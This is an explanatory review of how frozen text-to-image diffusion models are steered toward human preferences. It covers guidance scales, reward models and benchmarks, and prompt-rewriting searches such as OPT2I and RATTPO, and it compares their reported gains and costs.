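# Aligning text-to-image diffusion models with human preferences without training them: prompts, negative prompts and latents compared

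## How a frozen image model is steered and how preference is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by removing noise in small steps. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way or nearly so. These models learn from huge collections of captioned images, but they often produce pictures a person would not have chosen, with an extra limb, three dogs instead of the four in the prompt, or an unappealing composition. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of this problem to the training data, which is noisy and differs from what users ask for.

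Aligning a text-to-image model with human preferences means shifting its output toward pictures people would choose. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or adds new ones. The alternative is to keep the model frozen, leaving its weights unchanged, and adjust everything else that affects the picture.

### From noise to picture

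Working on pixels is slow, so most of these models work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 512-by-512 picture has 786,432 colour values and its latent has 16,384. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors that the image model takes as input at every step.

In training, a program takes the latent of a real image, mixes in a random amount of Gaussian noise, and adjusts the network until it can predict the noise. Generation runs the process backwards:

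1. Draw the starting noise z_T, an array of random numbers in the shape of a latent.
2. Feed the network the current latent z_t, the step number and the text embedding. It returns a noise prediction e.
3. Apply the sampler, a fixed numerical rule that removes part of the predicted noise and gives the next latent.
4. After T steps, pass the final latent through the decoder.

The number of steps, T, is typically a few dozen, though some models need only one to four. Flow-matching models differ in what the network predicts, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes as a velocity. The sampler follows the equation dx/dt = v(x, y, t), where y is the prompt, to turn a noise sample into an image. The difference matters little for steering, because both kinds of model turn random numbers into an image in a set number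 of network calls.

Some samplers add fresh noise at each step. With a deterministic sampler, which adds none, the picture depends only on the starting noise, the prompt, the negative prompt (text naming what the image should not show) and the sampler's settings. Changing only the starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, perhaps a much better one, so the noise is as much a way to control the picture as the wording is.

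Xu and colleagues scored the model's running prediction of the finished image at each of 40 steps. Every prediction scored badly up to about step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores could generally separate good from bad only after step 30. At least with that scorer, most of the steps have to be run before weak candidates can be reliably identified and abandoned.

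### Guidance, and what can change while the weights stay fixed

At each step nearly every such system makes two noise predictions and combines them:

e = e_n + w(e_c − e_n)

This is classifier-free guidance, where e_c is the prediction with the prompt, e_n is the prediction with an empty or negative prompt, and w is the guidance scale. The negative prompt affects the result only through e_n. Setting w = 1 gives e_c, and larger values push the latent away from the e_n prediction and past the e_c one. For example, if one entry of the latent has e_n = 0.20 and e_c = 0.30, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95.

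Changing the guidance scale alone affects which images people prefer. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected users' choices between images from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL. Users usually preferred images generated at scale 9 to those at scale 3, even though the scale 9 images scored worse on a standard measure of resemblance to real photographs.

With the weights fixed, these things remain open to change:

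- the prompt, or its embedding directly
- the negative prompt, or its embedding
- the guidance scale
- the starting noise
- the sampling path, meaning the number of steps, any noise added along the way and any correction to the latents in between
- the number of pictures generated, and which one to keep

### Liking a picture and getting what one asked for

Aesthetic preference and faithfulness to the prompt are separate goals, and a method can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four stop signs", and one picture shows three signs against a gorgeous sunset while another shows four signs on a grey street, slightly out of focus. Many people would like the sunset picture more, but only the street picture matches the prompt.

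Most preference data mix an image's attractiveness with its match to the text. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, had people rank images by overall preference and acknowledged that the two can conflict. Researchers who want to measure faithfulness alone have to ask annotators for it. *TIFA* (2023) instructed its annotators to judge the match with the text and not image quality. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, asked every annotator about both, so that those who disliked an image could say so separately from their answer about faithfulness.

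### Reward models trained on human choices

A reward model gives an image and its prompt a single score r(x, c) meant to predict human judgement. Nearly all of them learn from pairs: a person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one. Training then fits the Bradley–Terry rule, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as

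P(x_w beats x_l | c) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image, a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap enters the loss. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, so the scores rank images within a prompt and are shakier as a comparison between prompts.

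ImageReward was trained on 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. Annotators rated each picture for match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt. PickScore, the model from *Pick-a-Pic*, was trained on 583,747 examples from a web app whose users judged images for their own prompts. It is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one space so that matching pairs lie close together. HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP, and its data set has 798,090 choices by paid annotators, 645,090 of them for training.

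Its successor, HPSv3, starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also reads images. Reports of its training set's size differ. Su and colleagues give both 1.2 million and 1.3 million pairs, while *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) gives 1.5 million. Unlike the older sets, *HPSv3++* (2026) has separate labels for the two goals, with about 95,000 pairs judged on following the text and 117,000 on looks. All its pairs come from a single generator, Qwen-Image. The largest collection is around 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, used to train a reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). That paper notes that its preference score does not explicitly monitor adherence to the prompt, so it adds separate faithfulness scores.

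The older aesthetic predictor, which many steering papers still report, scores an image without using the prompt. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the score as an estimate, on a 1–10 scale, of how much people would like the image.

### Measures of faithfulness

CLIPScore, the simplest measure, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, with no preference training. It takes little compute but often misses errors of composition, such as a red cube on a blue ball when the prompt asked for a blue cube on a red ball.

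Later measures use a model that can answer questions about images. VQAScore asks one question containing the whole prompt and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. TIFA has a language model break the prompt into small questions (is there a dog? is it brown?) and counts the correct answers. DSG, the Davidsonian Scene Graph, also breaks the prompt into questions but arranges them by dependency, so that the dog's colour earns no credit when there is no dog.

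GenEval has 553 template prompts covering single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts, positions and the assignment of colours to objects. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and the coordinates of their bounding boxes determine whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. *GenEval* (2023) reported 83% agreement with human annotators, compared with 80% for CLIPScore and 88% among the annotators themselves.

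Kamath and colleagues gathered over 23,000 annotations on images from eight generators and found that GenEval's agreement with people has declined as generators improved. The automatic score was 44.8 and the human score 42.5 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 75.4 and 93.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and its bounding-box rule rejects a correct image of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap. The 17.7-point error for Gemini is far larger than the gains of two or three points that papers routinely report on the benchmark. GenEval is also close to saturated, since people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct when the prompts were rewritten.

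### How far the scores agree with people

Accuracy here means the share of image pairs on which the scorer and the human label favour the same picture, so random guessing gets 50%. Su and colleagues measured it on ImageRewardDB, the dataset used to build ImageReward. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives figures for HPDv3, the dataset used to build HPSv3, and for the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025). The HPSv3++ row comes from its own paper, and the VQAScore figure from Hu and colleagues.

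| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 57.1% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | – | – | 58.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| HPSv3++ | 66.0% | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 76.6% | 75.1% |

These numbers mean little without the human ceiling. On ImageRewardDB, annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so a score of 65 is about as good as one more annotator. On *Pick-a-Pic*, PickScore's 70.5% beat the 68.0% of human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind. (Ties earn half a point there, so random guessing gets 56.8%.)

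Disagreement among human raters does not explain the low scores on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs with clear human agreement (95.3% for image generation), yet the specialised reward models scored between 54% and 60%. They also removed pairs on which nine AI judges were nearly unanimous, which makes the test harder than everyday use. Even so, general VLMs given a simple instruction do far better than HPSv3, which drops from 77% on data similar to its own to 60% here.

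Noisy labels may account for part of the gap on other benchmarks. *RubricRM* (2026) had three experts re-label pairs from one of them, GenAI-Bench, and kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also tends to remove close calls, which are harder for everyone.

Steering a frozen model produces close comparisons, because every candidate comes from the same generator. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, agreement fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. People also find close comparisons harder. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable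 Diffusion 1.4.

Su and colleagues tested how much the score reflects the content of the picture. They held the image fixed and offered one correct and one incorrect caption, so differences in appearance played no part in the comparison. On a test of spatial relations between objects, ImageReward scored 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the VLM it was built on scores 97.0% without any preference training. Across all their visual tests, preference training lowered that VLM's average score from 89.4% to 76.5% while raising its agreement with human choices from 56.6% to 66.8%. Their explanation, which fits the numbers well, is that two images for one prompt usually differ in style, flaws and correctness all at once, and style is the easiest to learn. When they added training pairs with one image and two captions, their own reward model kept much more of its visual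 understanding and still reached 66.3% on ImageRewardDB.

VLM judges are much more reliable on narrow factual questions. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the best judge matched human answers on 93.0% of 1,810 yes/no questions about images. *KnowVis* (2026) reports 94.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a separate set of questions. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because answering "is there a second cup?" is a different task from choosing between two pictures. Still, with a recent judge, improvements in faithfulness can now be measured more reliably than improvements in how much people like the result.

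### The distribution both approaches aim at

Fine-tuning and steering share a mathematical target. Let p(x|c) be the probability that the frozen model produces image x for prompt c. The reward-tilted distribution is

p*(x|c) = p(x|c) · exp(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β gives the reward great weight, and a large β leaves the model almost as it was. (Notation differs: in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) β multiplies the reward, so large and small change places.)

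In a simplified version of the earlier stop sign example, the model can produce only three pictures. The reward model, like many real ones, gives more weight to how a picture looks than to whether it shows the right number of objects.

| Picture | p | r | p* at β = 1 | p* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry street, two signs | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Plain photo, four signs | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
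| Striking sunset, three signs | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. Average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 at β = 1 and to 1.59 at β = 0.5. The probability of the only correct picture, with four signs, rises from 30% to 38% and then falls to 27%. Moderate pressure on an imperfect reward improved faithfulness here, but more pressure undid the gain while the reward kept rising.

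The formula is the exact solution to the problem of maximising the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. In the example with β = 1, the original model scores its average reward of 0.50, since its divergence is zero. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.06 and a divergence of 0.30, which gives a score of about 0.77 when calculated before rounding. Always producing the sunset gives the full reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, so it scores −0.30, lower than the original model.

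KL-regularised fine-tuning works on that objective directly. It changes the weights until ordinary sampling draws from something close to p*, after which each picture costs what it always did. Steering has to get there during sampling, and the difficulty is that the reward applies only to finished pictures while the decisions come earlier. Ouyang and colleagues show that the correct direction at step t is a sum:

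∇ log p_t(x_t|c) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0,c)/β) | x_t]

The frozen model supplies the left-hand term. The other is a look-ahead term, which averages over all the finished pictures x_0 that could result from the partly denoised x_t. Computing that average requires finishing many pictures at every step, so a common shortcut scores only the picture the model currently predicts. This takes less compute but is biased. When Ouyang and colleagues tried such guidance with PickScore, low strengths changed almost nothing and high strengths left visible artefacts. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) criticises existing approximations for needing either compute-heavy gradients or extra sampling runs. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning also has to estimate the look-ahead term, and usually does so noisily, according to *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026).

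*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents the steering methods it reviews as approximations to p*. This view is helpful, but it doesn't fit some other methods, which adjust the noise or the wording to raise the score and include no KL term. Their images are kept near the original distribution only indirectly, such as by a limit on the number of attempts or by the range of images the frozen model can produce. These methods are therefore more exposed to reward hacking, where the score rises but people don't judge the images to be better.

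### What counts as training-free

Strictly, a method is training-free if it requires no new training, either of the image model or of an addition to it. It may use an existing scoring model. Generating several pictures and keeping the one with the highest PickScore is therefore training-free, although PickScore itself was trained on more than half a million human judgements. Adjusting the starting noise for a picture by gradient descent is also training-free, because the noise is an input to the model and the adjustment isn't carried over to the next picture.

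Uehara and colleagues distinguish between avoiding fine-tuning and avoiding training altogether. They describe many inference-time methods as free of fine-tuning and, given a reward function, free of training as well. Other papers use the terms more loosely, and a label such as "plug-and-play" or "finetuning-free" may mean only that the image model's weights do not change. Ouyang and colleagues correctly call their diffusion method "finetuning-free", but it requires training a separate guidance network to estimate the look-ahead term. They report that it uses at least 60% less computation than fine-tuning-based models.

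## Rewriting the prompt with a language model: OPT2I and RATTPO

The prompt is the easiest thing to change when the model is frozen. Rewriting it requires no access to the weights, latents or sampler, so it works even on a commercial system that only accepts text and returns a picture. A language model can produce hundreds of new wordings, but it is harder to determine which ones give better pictures, where "better" can mean more attractive or closer to the request.

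### From a trained rewriter to rewriting by default

Early users of Stable Diffusion learned to append style words and artists' names to their prompts. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, used such prompts to train Promptist, the first well-known automatic rewriter. They collected 90,000 of them from Lexica, a public gallery, and made plainer versions of each. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to turn the plain versions back into the originals, and improved it by reinforcement learning. Given "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", Promptist adds "digital Art", the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and a mention of ArtStation, a site where artists post their work.

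Promptist's reward added the gain in aesthetic score to a relevance term, min(20s − 5.6, 0), where s is the CLIP similarity between the new image and the original prompt. A KL penalty also discouraged the rewriter from departing from its earlier behaviour. The relevance term reaches its maximum of zero at s = 0.28, so higher similarity adds nothing to the reward. Below that the penalty is mild, at 0.4 points when s = 0.26. On prompts from real users, the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 while the similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26, a trade that this reward favours.

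Three annotators generally found the pictures from Promptist's prompts more pleasing than those from the original prompts. But Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that Promptist made the pictures less faithful, lowering the DSG score by more than three points on both image models they tried.

Promptist leaves the image model frozen but still needs training of its own. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) puts that training at 80 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, and a different reward would require new training.

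OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, used GPT-4 without the special training to rewrite every prompt before it reached the image model. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which documents the version on its Azure cloud, gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt is several sentences long and adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks and Mount Rainier. As a safety measure, the rewriting also steered requests away from public figures and trademarked characters, and Azure customers could not turn it off. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on Azure in March 2026.

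Prompt rewriting continued after that model. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, when a developer calls the image tool from a language model such as GPT-5.5, that model automatically revises the prompt and returns the revision in a separate field. OpenAI's guide of the same name also describes a more direct route, the Image API, which it recommends for single pictures. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists four versions of Imagen 3 and 4 that have a rewriter on by default, and warns that turning it off may affect image quality and how well the image matches the prompt. Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original was under 30 words, so people who write longer prompts can't see how they were changed.

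These companies describe rewriting the prompt once, before any image is generated. OPT2I and RATTPO instead try many wordings, evaluate the resulting images and keep the wordings that work best.

### Scoring against the original prompt

Both methods search for the same thing. Let p₀ be the user's prompt, G(p, ε) the picture that the frozen model makes from prompt p and starting noise ε, and R a reward. The best rewrite is

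p* = argmax over p in M(p₀) of E_ε[ R(G(p, ε), p₀) ]

where M(p₀) is the set of prompts that keep the meaning of p₀. In practice a program estimates the expectation by making n pictures from n fixed noise samples and averaging their scores.

The image model draws the picture from the rewritten prompt p, but the score measures how well the picture matches the user's original prompt p₀. Suppose the user asks for four stop signs and the language model proposes "a stop sign". Nearly every picture would match the new prompt perfectly but score poorly against the original. If the search scored pictures against their own prompts instead, it would drift toward whatever is easiest to draw.

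Averaging a prompt's score over several noise samples also helps distinguish good wording from lucky noise. A prompt that scores well over ten samples will probably do well on the eleventh, so the user can keep generating images from it without using more compute per image than usual.

However, the score can penalise a rewrite for losing something the user mentioned, but it does little to limit what the rewrite adds. Adding a golden sunset to "a photo of four stop signs" doesn't contradict the prompt, so if the reward model scores sunsets highly, the search will tend to add them. Only an instruction to the language model to preserve the meaning keeps the search inside M(p₀).

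### OPT2I

Mañas and colleagues built OPT2I on OPRO, a general technique from 2023 in which a language model receives earlier solutions with their scores and proposes better ones. The loop runs as follows:

1. Generate four pictures from the user's prompt, using four fixed noise samples, and average their faithfulness scores.
2. Give the language model the task, the five best prompts so far and their scores, in ascending order.
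3. Ask it for five new wordings.
4. Generate four pictures from each, score them against the user's prompt and update the list.
5. Repeat for up to 30 rounds, or until a prompt gets a perfect score.

A full-length run produces 150 prompts and 600 pictures. Mañas and colleagues found a single overall score too coarse as feedback, so they also gave the language model a score for each part of the prompt. DSG scores can show, for example, that the bicycle was there but the snow was missing. The rewrites often described the missing thing in more detail, changing "a flower" to "a vibrant flower arrangement", or moved it to the front of the sentence.

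OPT2I raised the DSG score by 22.24 points on 185 difficult prompts from the PartiPrompts collection, with LDM-2.1 generating the images and Llama 2 rewriting the prompts. Asking Llama 2 for 150 paraphrases at once, without feedback, and keeping the best one raised the score by 19.22 points. On ordinary photo captions, the gains were 11.21 and 10.67 points, respectively. Most of OPT2I's gain therefore comes from trying many wordings and checking them, and only a small part from learning between rounds.

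The search can also find prompts that score well but produce images that don't match the request. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt reached a DSG score of 100%, even though the pictures still showed the wrong number of cups. Mañas and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for such a score may make its blind spots worse.

Early stopping shortens the search considerably. On V100s, the average search took about 7 rounds (roughly 10 minutes) for a photo caption and about 20 rounds (roughly 28 minutes) for a PartiPrompts prompt. That is acceptable for making a poster but too slow for a chat interface.

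### RATTPO

OPT2I's instructions tell the language model what the score measures. This is awkward if the reward changes often, or if it represents one person's taste and nobody can describe it. Kim, Cha and colleagues found that without such a description, OPRO needed about twice as many prompts to reach the same reward. In their method, RATTPO (Reward-Adaptive Test-Time Prompt Optimization), the language model works out a description itself.

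The first round is just eight paraphrases of the user's prompt. Each of the 19 rounds after that has these steps:

1. Show the language model up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst prompts so far, with their scores. It infers K = 4 hypotheses, each naming an aspect of the picture that might raise the score if the prompt were more specific about it.
2. For each hypothesis, make a separate call that also includes the eight best prompts, and ask for two rewrites of the original.
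3. Generate ten pictures from each of the eight new prompts, score them against the original prompt and add the averages to the history.

After 20 rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring prompt. The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main experiments, receives only prompts and their scores, not images.

One test prompt asks only for a car driving on a road. With ImageReward as the target, the search starts with eight paraphrases of that prompt and 80 images. The hypotheses that Kim, Cha and colleagues print from later rounds include giving the road a visually compelling natural setting; specifying the light, weather and time of day; and defining the surrounding landscape while keeping the driving central. Each hypothesis leaves the details open, so two rewrites under "choose a setting" might try a coast and a forest, and their scores then show which setting to pursue. The winning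 prompt describes a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road among olive trees and lavender fields.

With DSG as the target, the hypotheses focus on the requested objects rather than the scenery, which the same procedure improves for the other reward. For a painting of a raccoon with a top hat, a cane and a garbage bag, one hypothesis is to make the cane and the bag unmistakably visible as separate objects. The final prompt therefore includes a narrow cane in one paw and a separate large black bag.

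#### What it gained

The main tests use SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one denoising step. The tests with ImageReward and LLMGrader (a score from 0 to 100 given by a VLM) use 64 short prompts written by ChatGPT. The DSG tests use the 64 PartiPrompts on which SDXL-Turbo did worst. The tests with ViPer, which predicts a person's taste from pictures they liked and disliked, cover ten users with ten prompts each. All scores come from ten noise samples not used in the search.

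| Method | ImageReward | DSG | LLMGrader | ViPer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.813 | 0.475 | 86.0 | 0.497 |
| Promptist, best of 16 rewrites | 1.092 | 0.552 | 91.9 | 0.533 |
| Best of 160 paraphrases | 1.062 | 0.617 | 90.2 | 0.592 |
| OPRO, no reward description | 1.144 | 0.619 | 91.8 | 0.621 |
| OPRO, handwritten description | 1.184 | 0.649 | 93.6 | – |
| OPT2I, searching on DSG | 0.827 | 0.643 | 86.6 | 0.478 |
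| RATTPO | 1.191 | 0.650 | 93.6 | 0.694 |

RATTPO outperforms the other methods that receive no description of the reward, and it does better with 80 prompts than they do with 160. It performs about as well as methods that do receive a description, without needing anyone to write one. The differences between RATTPO and OPRO with a handwritten description (0.007 on ImageReward, 0.001 on DSG) are too small to be meaningful over 64 prompts.

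Paraphrasing does well here too, accounting for about two thirds of RATTPO's gain on ImageReward and four fifths of its gain on DSG. On personal taste, however, RATTPO gains roughly twice as much as paraphrasing (0.197 against 0.096). The prompts it found for one user raised the predicted scores of the other nine by only 0.021, so the search was adapting to each person's taste and not just producing images that people like in general.

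Improving one of the two goals can do little for the other. In the OPT2I row, searching for faithfulness raised DSG by 0.168 but hardly changed ImageReward and slightly lowered the ViPer score. Promptist improved DSG here, whereas Mañas and colleagues found that it lowered DSG, probably because here it had 16 attempts per prompt and the program kept the one with the best DSG.

To test whether the improvement was specific to one scorer, Kim, Cha and colleagues rescored the same pictures with models that had played no part in the search. The pictures optimised for ImageReward rose from 0.260 to 0.279 on HPSv2.1, a version of the HPSv2 reward model. Those optimised for DSG rose from 0.504 to 0.635 when another VLM answered the questions, about three quarters of the gain on the original scorer. This is good evidence against gross reward hacking, though two reward models trained on similar human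 choices may well overrate the same scenery.

There are no human ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, an ImageReward gap of 0.378 means roughly a 59% chance that a person prefers the new picture, which is a real but modest improvement for the effort.

The four competing hypotheses are important. With only one hypothesis per round, the ImageReward score was 1.124, worse than OPRO, which uses none, presumably because a wrong guess wastes the whole round. Two hypotheses gave 1.171 and eight gave 1.183. Showing the language model the worst prompts as well as the best helped less, adding 0.008 to the ImageReward score and 0.011 to the DSG score.

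#### What it costs

A budget of 160 prompts means generating 1,600 pictures for one request, because each prompt needs ten. The reward model has to score every picture, and the search also makes 95 calls to the language model after the first round. With DSG, the search stops early if a prompt gets a perfect score.

The search is manageable with SDXL-Turbo because 1,600 pictures take only 1,600 network calls. With a model that uses 50 steps and classifier-free guidance, which requires two calls per step, a single picture takes 100 calls and the same search would take 160,000. Kim, Cha and colleagues also tested RATTPO on FLUX.1-schnell, which needs four steps, and it raised ImageReward by 0.396, compared with 0.216 for paraphrasing.

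### Does rewriting override what the user meant?

A common objection to rewriting prompts is that the image may no longer match what the user asked for. Kim, Cha and colleagues checked for this by giving a separate language model the original and optimised prompts and asking whether the style, objects, attributes, counts or relations had drifted. The language model found no drift in RATTPO's prompts for either ImageReward or DSG. For Promptist, in the DSG test, it found drift in 7.8% to 15.6% of prompts, depending on the element.

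That result is narrower than it sounds, because the judge is instructed to count a new prompt as drifting only if it removes or contradicts something the original stated. Compatible additions don't count. By this standard the cream-coloured car among the lavender fields has not drifted, even though it is useless to someone who had a wet motorway in mind and didn't think to say so.

Even a light rewrite adds details the user didn't choose. The example in OpenAI's documentation is "a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", where either animal could have the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and that the style is warm and heartwarming. Most people would probably be happy with these changes.

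Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured the damage rewriting does when users know exactly what they want. In a preregistered online experiment in December 2023, they showed each participant one of 15 target images and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They were paid $4, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,893 people in the analysis to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. Participants didn't know that their prompts might be rewritten.

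Jahani and colleagues measured success as the CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the target, averaged over ten pictures per prompt. DALL-E 3 without rewriting beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164, but with rewriting by only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When they read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

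The percentage makes the effect look bigger than it was. DALL-E 3's whole advantage was about 0.19 standard deviations, so the loss from rewriting was about 0.11. But the hidden instruction didn't suppress all rewriting, so the estimate is probably too low.

The task is also the least favourable one for a rewriter, because every detail it invents is an error when the aim is to copy a particular image. Someone who types five words and hopes for something nice has no target image, so invented details are not errors. The experiment did not measure whether people liked the pictures, and it tested only one rewriter, from 2023.

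People are also good at rewriting prompts. Jahani and colleagues took the prompts that participants had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3, which produced about half of the newer model's advantage. The other half came from how participants using DALL-E 3 changed their prompts after seeing its images, mostly by making them longer and refining earlier attempts. Those longer prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. How well a wording works therefore depends partly on the image model, and a rewriter that never sees the images can't learn which wordings suit that model.

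The objection therefore holds when a system rewrites a precise request without showing the user, but it is weak for short, open requests. Showing the user the new prompt and letting them turn rewriting off would answer much of it. A reward based on the user's own taste, as in the ViPer tests, goes further because it provides some basis for choosing between additions. So far, those tests have used a model of each user to do the scoring, not the users themselves.

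### Rewriting or simply drawing more pictures

Any search over prompts generates hundreds of pictures, and the same computation could instead be used to generate pictures from the original prompt and keep the best one. Mañas and colleagues compared these approaches using 600 pictures per prompt. By DSG score, the best pictures from OPT2I beat the best from the original prompt, which beat the best from random paraphrases. The second result reverses the usual order, in which paraphrases beat the original. A paraphrase can be the better prompt on average, but if the user needs just one good picture out of 600, it is safer to generate them all from the original than to divide them among 150 untested paraphrases.

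*Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic budget of 20 pictures. Its method, PRIS, draws ten and has a VLM check each element of the prompt in each picture. It then picks out the elements that fail in more than half of the five best pictures. A language model rewrites the prompt to stress those elements, and PRIS draws ten more pictures from the new prompt, reusing the starting noise of the five best.

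When the prompt asked for wooden spoons and plates and a fork that is not wooden, the image model kept producing wooden forks. Rewriting the prompt to ask for a silver fork worked. These models commonly handle negation poorly, and here the rewrite expressed the user's intention better than the original wording.

The tests used FLUX.1-dev and 320 prompts from GenAI-Bench. "Expanded" means a language model first lengthened the prompt without seeing any pictures. The methods could use VQAScore during the search, but not DA-Score, which checks the parts of a prompt with a different model.

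| Method | VQAScore | DA-Score (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, original prompt | 0.718 | 0.681 |
| Best of 20, original prompt | 0.783 | 0.682 |
| PRIS, original prompt | 0.854 | 0.707 |
| One picture, expanded prompt | 0.769 | 0.695 |
| Best of 20, expanded prompt | 0.829 | 0.710 |
| PRIS, expanded prompt | 0.853 | 0.713 |

With the original prompt, PRIS clearly beats drawing 20 pictures and picking the best, which raised the score used for picking but left the held-out score unchanged. After ordinary expansion, the held-out advantage of PRIS shrinks to a negligible 0.003. A single picture from one expanded prompt even scores higher on the held-out measure than the best of 20 from the original prompt. For still images, at least when the aim is to show everything in the prompt, most of the benefit seems to come from ordinary expansion, which takes little compute, is done without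 looking at the pictures, and is already the default in commercial systems.

Kim, Xu and colleagues also counted the time spent on checking and rewriting. Best-of-N made 4,000 network calls in the time PRIS took to make 1,000, but PRIS still had the higher VQAScore, 0.834 against 0.790. VQAScore was available during the search, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the held-out column.

An alternative to rewriting the prompt is to edit the picture itself. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) use a VLM as a critic. After each picture, the critic writes a short correction and chooses one of four actions: stop, edit the current picture, go back and edit the previous one, or start again with a revised prompt. Only the last action rewrites the prompt, as OPT2I does. The two editing actions need a second model that edits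 images, but no model needs training.

In one of their examples, the prompt is "A mouse hidden by a key", and the first picture shows a mouse holding a key. Over three rounds of prompt edits, the mouse moves further behind the key until it is hidden. This approach suits prompts with many parts because the model can get some of them right and then work on the rest, whereas a picture generated independently has to get everything right at once.

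The following figures are for Qwen-Image on prompts from ConceptMix, a benchmark whose prompts each combine a set number of concepts, here five to seven. Each call to the generator or editor counts as one unit.

| Budget | Independent pictures, keep the best | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 calls | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 8 calls | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| 16 calls | 52.1% | 69.2% |

Eight refinement calls did better than 16 independent pictures. Two parallel chains of eight steps did about as well as a single chain of 16 (69.6%). Refinement helped more with complex prompts. In the full test, with a budget of 16 and two chains, it raised the share of fully correct pictures from 49.6% to 66.5% for the most complex prompts, but only from 92.8% to 96.5% for the simplest. On a second benchmark it did not improve colours or textures, which Qwen-Image already handles well.

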